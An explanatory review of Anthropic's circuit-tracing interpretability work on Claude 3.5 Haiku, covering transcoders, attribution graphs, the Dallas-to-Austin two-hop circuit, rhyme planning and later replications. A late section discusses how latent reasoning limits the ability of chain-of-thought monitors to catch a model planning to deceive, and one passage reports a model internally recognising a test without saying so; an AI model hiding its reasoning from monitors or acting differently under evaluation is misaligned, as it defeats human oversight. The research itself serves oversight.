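# On the Biology of a Large Language Model: rhyme planning, two-hop reasoning and their replication

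## How did the researchers trace the steps inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, and how reliable is the method?

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* is a paper in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out how neural networks arrive at their outputs. Jack Lindsey, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published it on March 27, 2025. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, the lightweight commercial model Anthropic had released in October 2024. In the best-known case studies, Haiku seems to pick a rhyme before it writes the line, uses "Texas" as an intermediate step to get from Dallas to Austin, adds numbers along parallel paths, and uses the same concepts across several languages.

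These findings all rest on one method, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) described in *Circuit Tracing*, published the same day as *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. How far to trust the explanations of the rhyme and Texas examples depends a good deal on how well that method works.

### From neurons to features

Haiku is a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. It splits text into tokens (words, pieces of words and punctuation marks) and repeatedly predicts the next one. At each token position, the model keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information from earlier positions to later ones. A multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, then processes each position separately with a large bank of simple units called neurons. Both parts add their results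 to the residual stream, so later layers can use the results of earlier ones. After the last layer, the model turns the residual stream into a score, or logit, for each token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a more likely token.

It is hard to tell what an MLP is doing from which neurons fire, because a single neuron often fires for several seemingly unrelated things. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a model has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept across many of them.

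Ameisen and colleagues got around this by training a second network to imitate the MLPs using more readable parts. They call it a cross-layer transcoder. Its units, called features, tend to respond to one recognisable concept each, and only a few are active at a time. A feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. In symbols, with $x^{\ell}$ for the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $a^{\ell}$ for the activations of that layer's features and $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ for the transcoder's imitation of the MLP output $y^{\ell}$:

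$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\left(W_{enc}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\right), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

JumpReLU is a function that outputs zero until its input passes a threshold. Training minimizes the squared difference between $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ and $y^{\ell}$ plus a penalty on active features. The penalty keeps the number of active features small.

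The transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on a typical token. Its normalised reconstruction error is 21.7%, so it does not capture a fair amount of what the MLPs do. Ameisen and colleagues also studied a small 18-layer research model, where the error was about 11.5% with 10 million features and 88 active per token.

### Building the graph

Swap the MLPs for the transcoder and the result is a replacement model. On the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token agreed with the original's 50% of the time. (That figure is sometimes taken to describe Haiku, and it doesn't. It also comes from a test set without the easy cases: Ameisen and colleagues kept only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence.)

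Matching the original model's output half the time is not good enough for studying a particular answer, so the researchers repair the replacement model separately for each prompt. They add an error node wherever the transcoder's output differs from the real MLP's, to make up the difference. They also hold the attention patterns (how much each position draws on each earlier one) and the scaling factors that normalise the model's activity fixed at their values from the original model's run. The repaired version then reproduces the original's output exactly, but only because these corrections supply whatever was missing. The match is therefore no evidence that the two models compute the answer in the same way.

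What the repair does buy is simple arithmetic. With attention fixed and the MLPs out of the way, the direct effect of one feature on another is linear, and an attribution graph is a diagram of those effects. For a source feature $s$ and a target feature $t$, the edge weight is the source's activation times a connection strength:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \left(W_{dec,\,s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}\right)^{T} J^{\blacktriangledown}_{c_s,\ell \,\to\, c_t,\ell_t}\, W_{enc,\,t}^{\ell_t}$$

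Here $W_{dec,s}$ is the source's output vector at each layer, and $W_{enc,t}$ is the input direction that activates the target. The matrix $J^{\blacktriangledown}$ describes how a signal travels through the residual stream and the fixed attention from the source's token position $c_s$ to the target's position $c_t$.

In an invented example, the prompt is "It was raining, so she opened her" and the target feature promotes "umbrella". A "rain" feature has activation 4.0 and connection strength 0.5, so its edge to the target is 2.0. An "opening something" feature (3.0 × 0.4) adds 1.2, an "indoors" feature (2.0 × −0.3) subtracts 0.6, and an error node adds 0.4 that the graph doesn't explain. The total input is 3.0, so the target fires if its threshold is 1.5. From the graph, researchers would predict that silencing the "rain" feature lowers the input to 1.0 and turns the "umbrella" feature off.

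The graph for a short prompt can have millions of edges, so the researchers prune it. They take the absolute value of every edge, rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to one, and add up the strength of all paths, of any length, from each node to the output. If $A$ now stands for the matrix of rescaled edges, the sum is $A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$. They then keep the nodes that together account for roughly 80% of the influence on the output, which typically removes nine in ten nodes and all but about one in five hundred edges.

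In the last step, researchers interpret the features and group related ones by hand. On the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model completes with "DAG", three features fire on the word "Digital" in different cases and contexts. Ameisen and colleagues treat the three as one "supernode" because only the word's first letter matters for the acronym. They tried automatic clustering but found no version that could make all the groupings they needed. Researchers therefore have to judge what each feature means and which features belong together, and they can be wrong. In arithmetic, where they could plot a feature's response to every problem, they found that relying on text examples alone had led them to mislabel features. Lindsey and colleagues did fix their labels and groupings before measuring the results of interventions, so they could not adjust them to fit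 those results.

### Testing the graph on the original model

An attribution graph describes the replacement model. To test whether it also describes Claude, the researchers suppress or inject a group of features in Claude itself and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts. In the acronym case, suppressing either the "Digital" or the "Analytics" group weakened a group that promotes words starting with "DA", as predicted.

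Intervening on a cross-layer feature is difficult because the feature writes to many layers, and adding its contribution at every layer risks counting its effect twice. Ameisen and colleagues address this with a method they call constrained patching. They choose a last layer for the intervention, compute in advance what the MLP outputs up to that layer would be with the feature changed, hold those outputs at the computed values, and let the model run normally from there on.

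Suppressing a feature tests only some of the links in a graph. Suppose a graph shows feature A exciting B, B exciting C, and C making some word more likely. When the researchers suppress A, B drops more or less automatically, because with attention frozen the link from A to B is a fixed weight. Agreement between the graph and the experiment is guaranteed within the range of held layers, so only the later links, to C and to the word, could fail. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge this and regard changes in the model's actual output as the most important form of validation. In the case studies too, a changed answer is much stronger evidence than a chart of features rising and falling together.

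To change an answer, the researchers often had to set features to negative multiples of their original value rather than switch them off, or inject new ones at well above their usual strength. They also tended to report the layer range with the largest effect. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that they need such large changes because their features capture each mechanism only in part. That seems plausible, but values far outside the normal range might also change the output through a route that the model does not ordinarily use.

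Ameisen and colleagues also removed every feature in the graph, one at a time, on 20 prompts, and compared the effect on later features with the influence that the graph assigned. The rank correlation was 0.72. This probably overstates the method's accuracy a little, because some of the feature pairs are direct neighbours, for which agreement is almost guaranteed. In a stricter test, they applied the same disturbance to the 18-layer model and to its repaired replacement, and compared what happened inside each. One layer later, the two responses pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is identical), with a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancies then compounded from layer to layer, with the sizes of the effects diverging much more than their directions, so short stretches of a graph are more reliable than long chains.

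### What a graph can hide

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter. They describe these cases as existence proofs, which can show that Haiku uses a mechanism on a given prompt but not how often it works that way.

Some of the failures have a known cause. The method copies attention patterns from the original run, so a graph shows what information moved between positions but not why. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku continues with "Sally", and the graph traces this to the earlier "Sally". It doesn't show that attention picked out that word because it followed an earlier "Aunt". For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer "B" to features marking B as correct, but doesn't show how the model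 matched B to 1945. The paper's circuit for antonyms has a similar gap.

Error nodes can hide the computation that researchers want to trace. Haiku refused a request for malware written in scrambled spelling, but Ameisen and colleagues could not trace where the refusal came from because nearly every node on the scrambled words was an error node. Graphs also show only active features, so they miss cases where a feature matters because it is inactive. For example, familiar names suppress Haiku's "can't answer" features, which the researchers found only by comparing prompts about known and unknown people.

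The most worrying risk is that a graph looks complete but is wrong. Ameisen and colleagues call a replacement model mechanistically unfaithful if it reaches the right activity by a different route from the original, and the cross-layer design makes this more likely in one respect. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a transcoder confined to single layers gave a path of seven "Copenhagen" features in a row. The cross-layer version collapsed these into features at layer 1, which made the graph far easier to read. But the single-layer version also showed "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features reinforcing each other through the layers, and if the original model does that too, the cross-layer graph leaves out part of how it works.

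### Checks and criticism from outside

Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the experiments on Haiku, because its weights are private. Replication on other models became practical in May 2025, when Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski of Anthropic's fellows programme released circuit-tracer. This open-source library builds attribution graphs from ready-made transcoders, prunes and displays the graphs, and runs interventions. It first supported two small open models, Google's Gemma 2 2B and Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, and later added others, including some of Alibaba's Qwen3 models. Computing time is one reason to start with small models. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that training a cross-layer transcoder would take about 210 hours on an Nvidia H100 chip for Gemma 2 2B, and about 3,844 hours for the 9B version.

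A good way to test such a method is to apply it to a circuit whose workings are already known, as the interpretability company Goodfire did in *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*. GPT-2 Small, an old and much-studied model, can complete "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a plausible later year. Hanna, Ollie Liu and Alexandre Variengien had shown in 2023 that certain MLP neurons do this by suppressing years before the starting year and promoting years after it. Goodfire trained its own cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features, built a graph for the 1711 prompt, and varied the starting year to see what the most influential features did.

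Many features did promote later years, and the method found them without the laborious experiments of the original study. But the top feature for the answer "18" mostly promoted years above 60 whatever the starting year, so it would favour 62 even for a war that began in 1790. Another had an effect only when the starting year was 11, which looks more like a lookup table than a comparison. One fairly influential feature favoured small numbers, the opposite of what the task needs. Goodfire sees these results as support for the method, though they give a less clean picture than the neurons did. It also notes that it chose the features from a single prompt and scored them in a way that was designed for ordinary neurons and may not carry over to transcoder features. The test did not include interventions, so we can't tell from it which description is closer to what GPT-2 does. It does show that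 a transcoder can break up a known computation in an unexpected way, and on Haiku there is usually no known answer to compare with.

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata raised a more basic objection in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, disputing the reason for building transcoders at all. Cammarata, a Goodfire researcher who helped publish the original evidence for superposition, now thinks he and others misread it. From preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) have one main job, and only 2–4% remain unexplained. He calls this a working hypothesis. His colleagues made the technical case in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). Shone and Dunlap (2026), from Anthropic's own fellows programme, also found support in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability,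 Part 1*. They studied what neurons output rather than what activates them, and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

Even if neurons are readable, there may be too many of them to manage. Tigges and colleagues kept only the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons per layer in one model, and its prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. Allowing the same rise in loss, inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested 23 open models and found that larger ones need a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number of them. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many per token as the smallest. Ameisen and colleagues had also tried neurons, and found that transcoders did clearly better on every measure they used, though they expected graphs built from neurons to yield insights too. If Cammarata is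 right, the transcoder was an avoidable source of error, but that wouldn't refute the findings about Haiku, which someone could check without it.

### Reading the model without a transcoder

Some of the later evidence does come from a tool that needs no transcoder. Anthropic's interpretability team introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each layer, the lens measures how a small change in the residual stream there would alter the final layer's residual stream, at the same token and at later ones, and averages the answer over a thousand varied prompts:

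$$J_{\ell} = \underset{p,\; t,\; t' \ge t}{\text{mean}} \; \frac{\partial z_{t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, $z_{t'}$ is the final layer's residual stream at the same or a later position $t'$, and $p$ runs over the prompts. Researchers multiply the model's current activity by $J_{\ell}$ and then apply the model's usual last step for scoring tokens. This gives a ranked list of words that the activity makes the model more likely to produce, now or later. Because each word has its own direction in the residual stream, researchers can also replace one word with another inside the model and see how the output changes.

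The averaging filters out quirks of single prompts, but it also means the lens alone can't show the steps behind any one answer. The basic version covers only single-token words, and its readings in roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, traced part of the noise to token positions that corrupt the average, and built an improved version called the J++ lens, which mostly discards those positions.

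Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from the aim behind the 2025 papers. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote on December 3 that the team's main aim had long been to understand a model's mechanisms fully, by taking it apart into readable components and describing how they interact. Over the past year the team has shifted towards work that it expects to help with safety within about 18 months. It did so partly out of urgency, because newer models such as Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their output reveals less. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a similar shift a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

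One of the team's newer methods translates a model's internal activity into ordinary text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe a piece of internal activity in words and another to reconstruct the activity from the description. The training rewards descriptions that allow a good reconstruction, but doesn't directly reward them for being true. Even so, when Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it, the descriptions helped to uncover cases in which the model internally represented a situation as a test without its output mentioning this.

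## Does the model work out "Texas" on its way to "Austin"?

Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Austin". A person would probably work this out in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital. Researchers call this a two-hop question and call the unstated middle term, here Texas, the bridge entity. But Dallas and Austin appear together in a lot of text, so a language model might instead have memorised that a sentence like this one ends in "Austin". Both routes give the same answer, so researchers have to look inside the model to tell which one it used.

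### The circuit in Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues found signs that the model works out "Texas" on its way to "Austin" and also takes a more direct route. In their attribution graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features. Features for the word "capital" activate a group they labelled "say a capital", which promotes the names of capital cities. The "Texas" and "say a capital" groups both feed a "say Austin" group, which makes "Austin" the likely next word. "Dallas" also links directly to "say Austin", bypassing "Texas".

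*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* checks the graph against Haiku itself by suppressing one group of features at a time. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened the "Texas" and "say Austin" features but barely changed "say a capital", and Haiku named other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left "Texas" roughly unchanged. When "say a capital" was suppressed, Haiku continued with something other than a capital. The changed answers matter most, because some of the agreement among features follows automatically from how these interventions work.

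The best evidence that the model works out "Texas" comes from replacing its "Texas" features with those for another place. Suppressing features can change an answer just by breaking something, but with a swap, researchers can predict the specific new answer. Lindsey and colleagues ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found the features that stood for California. Then they went back to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the "Texas" features and switched on the California ones. Haiku answered "Sacramento", which it wouldn't do if it relied only on a memorised link from Dallas to Austin. Swapping in other places worked too, but features for places that aren't US states had to be injected more strongly. They suggest that those features fit less naturally into the circuit already running on the prompt.

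The swap doesn't measure how much of Haiku's ordinary answer comes through Texas, because a strong enough California signal might override the direct Dallas-to-Austin link. None of these interventions isolates that link, so the graph is the only evidence for it.

### The same circuit in other models

Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, repeated the swap on Gemma 2 2B, a much smaller open model. They multiplied the "Texas" features by −4 and set the California features to ten times their original value. The probability of "Austin" fell from 44% to 9%, and "Sacramento" became the top answer at 30%. They report the Dallas test only for Gemma, not for Llama 3.2 1B, the other model their library initially supported.

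Gemma seems to have the shortcut as well. In a joint replication report from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire and two other groups, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe direct paths from Dallas to Austin in Gemma's graph, alongside the ones through Texas. As with Haiku, the evidence for the shortcut comes from a graph and not from an intervention.

Both results depend on transcoders, which might distort what they describe. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced the model's own neurons instead. On the Dallas question, they found 257 influential neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They chose 23 whose descriptions seemed especially meaningful and sorted them into six groups that match those in Haiku's graph: the five described above and one for the word "state". Scaling a group's activity up or down changed the model's top answer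 for every group except "state", and suppressing "Texas" made Llama name the capitals of other states.

A different model and a different method gave matching groups, although the researchers picked and sorted the neurons by hand with the Haiku circuit in mind. The groups also overlap more than their labels suggest. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston and the other to various places in Texas, so the "Dallas" step already includes a good deal of information about Texas.

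Arora and colleagues put together 50 such questions about state capitals. On all 50, they tested the most influential neuron in the "say a capital" group. By changing its activity, they could flip the top answer from the capital to the state (for example, from "Austin" to "Texas") in a majority of cases. This supports the idea that the model takes a separate step from state to capital on many prompts, but they did not test the full circuit on every question.

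### Swapping the middle step in newer Claude models

Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* tested a wider range of two-hop questions with the Jacobian lens, which gives each word its own direction in the residual stream. One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, though the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant" inside the model, the top answer changed from 8 to 6.

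The swap changes as little else as possible. Let $h$ be the residual stream at some position, and let $V = [v_s \; v_t]$ hold the directions for the original word and its replacement. The researchers compute

$$c = V^{\dagger} h, \qquad h_{\text{new}} = h + V\left(\sigma(c) - c\right)$$

Here $V^{\dagger}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$, so $c$ holds two numbers, the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the activity. $\sigma$ swaps them. If the activity contained 3 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant", it now contains 0.5 of "spider" and 3 of "ant". Everything outside those two directions stays the same.

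Across 50 two-hop prompts, swapping in a random replacement from the same category made the matching new answer the model's top answer in 54% of trials for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. These figures are success rates for the swap, not the models' accuracy on two-hop questions.

If the "spider" direction already contains some "8" and the "ant" direction some "6", swapping one for the other could change the answer without a second reasoning step. To check this, the researchers compared swapping the middle term with swapping the answer directly, at different depths in the model. If the middle term worked only by carrying the answer with it, both swaps should take effect at the same depth. The middle-term swap took effect a median of about 17 percent earlier, which is good evidence that the model uses the bridge entity before it has computed the answer.

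The researchers also built a second representation of each bridge entity without the lens, by averaging the model's activity over prompts that implied the same entity in different ways. They split this representation into the part that the lens's word directions could describe and the rest. The first part held about 10–15% of the variance. Swapping it redirected the answer on 61% of 90 prompts, while swapping the rest did so on 28%. That 28% fell to 6% when the researchers stopped the rest from acting through the word directions in later layers.

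A failed swap doesn't show that a model took a shortcut. In a related experiment, the researchers changed the subject of questions such as "the capital of France is", and the swaps failed mainly where the lens had detected the original concept only weakly. Swaps worked most reliably for countries and poorly for number words. Models might handle small numbers differently, or the lens might have the wrong directions for them.

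### How often can models combine two facts?

These experiments show that models sometimes take the middle step. They provide much less evidence about how often models can answer a two-hop question without writing out the steps, and older evidence on this was mixed. In 2024 Sohee Yang and colleagues found strong evidence that models took the first hop but weaker evidence for the second. Their later study tried to rule out shortcuts. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) interpret its results to mean that memorised answers could explain most, but not all, of the models' success. They also point out that it is hard to search a whole training corpus for such answers.

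Balesni and colleagues avoided this by inventing 693 pairs of facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". They trained four existing models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on the separate facts. For 450 of the pairs, they also included the combined question ("In which city was Russ's spouse born?") and its answer, so that the models could learn to combine two facts. They then tested the models on the combined questions for the other 243 pairs.

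The models learned the separate facts and did well on the test when they could write out the steps, but they scored no better than chance when they had to answer immediately. An early version of the paper called this the "two-hop curse".

One possible cause is the order in which the layers store the facts. Activity passes through a transformer's layers once, so a model has to look up Russ's wife in an earlier layer than Hay's birthplace. If the birthplace is stored too early, activity has already passed that layer by the time "Hay" is available. But if models stored facts in random layers, the order would be right about half the time, and accuracy should be near 50%. Balesni and colleagues also trained the first facts into the lower layers and the second facts into higher ones, but this didn't help. Directly training the model to represent the bridge entity internally didn't help either.

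Models did get some answers right when both facts appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. The same-document result is weak evidence of reasoning, because a model could learn to associate Russ with Showing without using Hay. Another experiment provides much stronger evidence. The researchers taught Llama 3 8B invented facts about real things, for example that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, and then asked questions that combined these with facts from its original training, such as facts about Scala. The model could not have memorised the answers, because nobody had written about Nadia before. Llama answered correctly on over 99% of the invented facts, about 65% of the real ones and roughly 20% of the combined questions.

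Balesni and colleagues therefore concluded that language models can definitely do two-hop reasoning internally, and that their earlier failure might have misled people about the models' limits. Llama's 20% is still far below the score of close to 65% it should have reached if combining facts added no errors.

### Why can a model know both facts and still fail?

In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) give a fairly detailed answer for a model small enough to study thoroughly. They trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on 40,000 made-up facts linking 2,000 entities. The training data included every fact on its own and many two-hop combinations, but they kept 5% of the facts out of the combinations.

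After long training, the model could answer new combinations if the second fact had already appeared in a two-hop example, even if the first fact came from the reserved 5%. When the second fact came from the reserved 5%, accuracy stayed near chance however long training continued.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure to which layers look up each fact. When the model answers a question about a single fact, its lower layers find the answer and its upper layers only pass it to the output. In a two-hop question, the lower layers find the bridge entity and the upper layers have to look up the second fact, which they can't do if they have only ever passed that fact along. One piece of evidence is that a linear map from layer 5 to the last layer fits almost perfectly on single facts but much less well on two-hop questions, where the upper layers have to look up the second fact.

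They then built a version that sends its activity through the same layers twice, so the layers that look up the first fact can also look up the second. Accuracy on the reserved second facts rose to 97% when the first fact was ordinary, and to 84% when both were reserved.

This fits the results of Balesni and colleagues surprisingly well. The models failed on invented second facts, which had never served as a second hop. Llama sometimes succeeded with real facts about Scala, which have probably played that role somewhere in the training data. The same pattern would also explain why the Dallas prompt works so well, since text that implies Texas without naming it and then depends on some fact about Texas must be very common. A model could therefore have a clean Dallas circuit and still fail often on rarer facts. But generalizing from a toy model to Haiku is a big step, and Balesni and colleagues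 leave the cause of their results open.

### Larger models do better

By January 2026, the best models could combine real facts much more often. One test asked questions like "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" These facts rarely appear together, so models were unlikely to have memorised the answers. Models had to answer immediately. Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of two-hop questions and 34% of three-hop questions right. Claude Opus 4 got 31% and 7%, and the much older GPT-4 got 9.7% of the two-hop questions. Every model was at or near chance on four-hop questions.

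For the Gemini and Opus scores, the prompt included meaningless filler after the question, the numbers from 1 to 300. Without it, Gemini's two-hop score was 46% and Opus's was 17%. The extra tokens presumably give a model more positions at which to compute. The Gemini figures may also be inaccurate, because users can't switch off that model's reasoning. The test counted any answer with visible reasoning as wrong, but some hidden reasoning may have gone undetected.

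Smaller models can struggle even when the prompt contains all the facts they need. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) gave models the birth years of three people and three sentences that each matched someone else to one of those years (for example, Bob shares a birth year with Ann). The model then had to give Bob's birth year without writing out any steps. Guessing among the three years would be right 33.3% of the time. Transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, were right only about 50% of the time, and most of that advantage over guessing vanished when 500 tokens of unrelated text separated the statements. But models of the same size were almost perfect at finding a birth year that the prompt stated directly. So recall wasn't the problem, at least for these models, which had only been pretrained. Claude Opus 4.5, by contrast, could follow two or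 three hops perfectly through lookup tables in its prompt if the question and tables were repeated.

### Can people rely on written reasoning to oversee models?

Many safety researchers hope to catch dangerous plans by reading the reasoning that models write out before they act. Relying on this would be much safer if models couldn't do complicated reasoning without writing it out. A firm two-hop limit would have been very good news, since a model that has to write out its steps to get from Russ to Showing probably also has to write out a plan to deceive.

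The evidence no longer supports a firm limit on what a model can work out without writing down its steps. In early 2026, longer chains of recalled facts still seemed to need writing out, but two-hop scores had risen a lot since GPT-4. Filler text can also improve a model's answer without showing a reader how the model reached it.

Trivia questions are also a poor test of the reasoning that people worry about. Balesni and colleagues point out that a model trying to deceive its evaluators may have most of the relevant facts in its prompt, where they can be easier to combine than remembered facts. They recommend testing oversight directly, by giving a model a realistic task and checking whether a second model that monitors its written reasoning catches any misbehaviour.

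## Does the model choose a rhyme before it writes the line?

To finish a rhyming couplet, a model has to end the second line on a word that rhymes and makes sense. It could improvise, writing one word at a time and looking for a rhyme only at the end, or it could plan, picking the last word first and then writing a line that leads to it. Lindsey and colleagues found good evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes plans, though they had expected it to improvise.

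### The starving rabbit

The main rhyming example in "On the Biology of a Large Language Model" begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and Haiku continues "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The attribution graph for "rabbit" showed that an important part of the circuit was active on the newline token, before Haiku had written any of the second line. Features for the sound at the end of "grab it" activated features for two words that rhyme with it, "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features then made Haiku more likely to end the line with "rabbit".

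To test this, the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and injected a "green" feature from another poem, one token position at a time. The line's last word changed only when they did this at the newline, a position called a planning site. They ran this test on a single poem.

The planned word also affected the words before it. In the graph for "like", the same "rabbit" features promoted phrases that make a comparison. When the researchers suppressed them, Haiku wrote "a powerful habit" instead of a comparison.

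This example involves two abilities, forward planning and backward planning. In forward planning, an internal representation of a later word causes the model to produce that word. In backward planning, the model also uses that representation to choose earlier words that lead up to it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) illustrates the difference with "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model might represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "Texas", and that representation might cause it to write "Austin" later. But it would write "is" in any case, so this would be forward planning only.

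Lindsey and colleagues also injected "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and Haiku ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light," it normally wrote "Illuminating the peaceful night", but with "rabbit" injected, it wrote "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit." The 70% measures how often the researchers could impose a plan on Haiku, not how often it plans on its own. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. Either Haiku doesn't always plan, or their transcoder missed some of the features.

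Earlier studies had mostly tried to read future words from a model's activity. Koyena Pal and colleagues did this in 2023 for upcoming tokens, and Zhichen Dong and colleagues in 2025 for properties of whole responses. But Hanna and Ameisen point out that a probe could also predict what comes after "0, 2, 4", and counting in twos doesn't require planning. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) proposes another explanation that doesn't involve planning, called breadcrumbs, in which what a model computes to predict the next word often happens to help with later words too.

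### Newer Claude models

Anthropic has since found similar behaviour in two newer models, using methods that don't involve a transcoder. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave the carrot couplet to Claude Opus 4.6 and used a natural language autoencoder to translate its activity at the newline into text. The description repeatedly mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and translated both versions back into activity. With $\Delta$ for the difference between the two results and $h$ for the model's activity at the newline, they then set

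$$h_{\text{new}} = h + \alpha\,\|h\|\,\frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|}$$

where $\alpha$ controls the strength of the change. Opus then wrote lines such as "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". This doesn't rhyme with "grab it", which suggests that the edit changed a planned word and not only a sound to match.

The edit worked only about half the time, and some results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that they may have edited the wrong layer, that the plan may be spread over several tokens, or that the translation back into activity was imperfect.

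The other example comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Given "The soldier marched into the night," Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". The Jacobian lens showed "fight" at the start of that line. When the researchers swapped "fight" for "light" inside the model, "coming fight" became "morning light". The change to the word before the rhyme could reflect backward planning, but adding "light" might also have made "morning" more likely without any plan, because the two words often go together. The researchers also made the swap at every token position, so the experiment can't show where any plan was stored.

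### Do open models plan their rhymes?

In 2026, researchers who looked for rhyme planning in many open models reached quite different conclusions. Maar, Paperno and colleagues, in *What's the Plan?*, call it a universal mechanism, present in models with 1 billion parameters or more. Hanna and Ameisen found that Qwen3 models plan forward but hardly ever backward in couplets. Ma and Rui, in *Where's the Plan?*, found only one model that relied on the newline. Jacopin, in *Planning or Improvisation?*, found none among the small models he tested.

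| Study | Models | Intervention | Where it changed the rhyme | Effect on earlier words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maar and colleagues | 23 Gemma, Qwen3 and Llama models, 1B–32B | Add the average difference between two rhyme sounds | Last word of the first line in all models; newline clearly only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B | Made the new rhyme more likely |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen3, 0.6B–14B | Suppress features for one sound and boost those for another | End of the first line, in the 8B and 14B models | Changed them, but without making the new rhyme more likely |
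| Ma and Rui | 14 Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models, 0.6B–70B | Copy activity from a prompt with another rhyme | Last word of the first line in most models; newline only in Gemma 3 27B | Not measured |
| Jacopin | Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen3 0.6B and 1.7B | Inject features for a word; in Gemma, also copy activity | Just before the rhyming word, never at the newline | Changed the first word of the line |

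Much of the disagreement is about what an intervention on the last word of the first line can prove. Maar and colleagues took lines ending in one sound, as in "sick", and lines ending in another, as in "pain". They averaged the model's activity at the last word for each group, subtracted one average from the other, and added 1.5 times the difference while the model read a new line ending in the first sound. The model then tended to rhyme with "pain". They count this as evidence of forward planning.

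But a model that improvises would do the same. At the end of the second line, it would use the activity resembling "pain" in the first line to choose a rhyming word. The intervention may have changed only the rhyme the model was matching, not a plan.

Qwen3 seems to work more or less like this. In the larger models, Hanna and Ameisen found features that become active near the end of the second line. These make the model attend back to the end of the first line and bring its rhyme sound forward. Changing that sound made the 14B model produce the new rhyme about 40% of the time. (It rhymed correctly only about 60% of the time without any intervention.)

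An effect at the newline is better evidence, because the newline contains no word to rhyme with. Ma and Rui tested for one with activation patching, copying activity from a prompt with a different rhyme. In Gemma 3 27B, patching the last word before the newline stopped changing the rhyme at around layer 30, and patching the newline started to change it at about the same depth. The newline effect peaked at layer 33, where 63% of the new lines ended in the copied rhyme. They traced most of this effect to five attention heads, the parts of an attention layer that each separately select which earlier tokens to draw on. Copying only what those heads passed from the last word to the newline produced the new rhyme 57% of the time.

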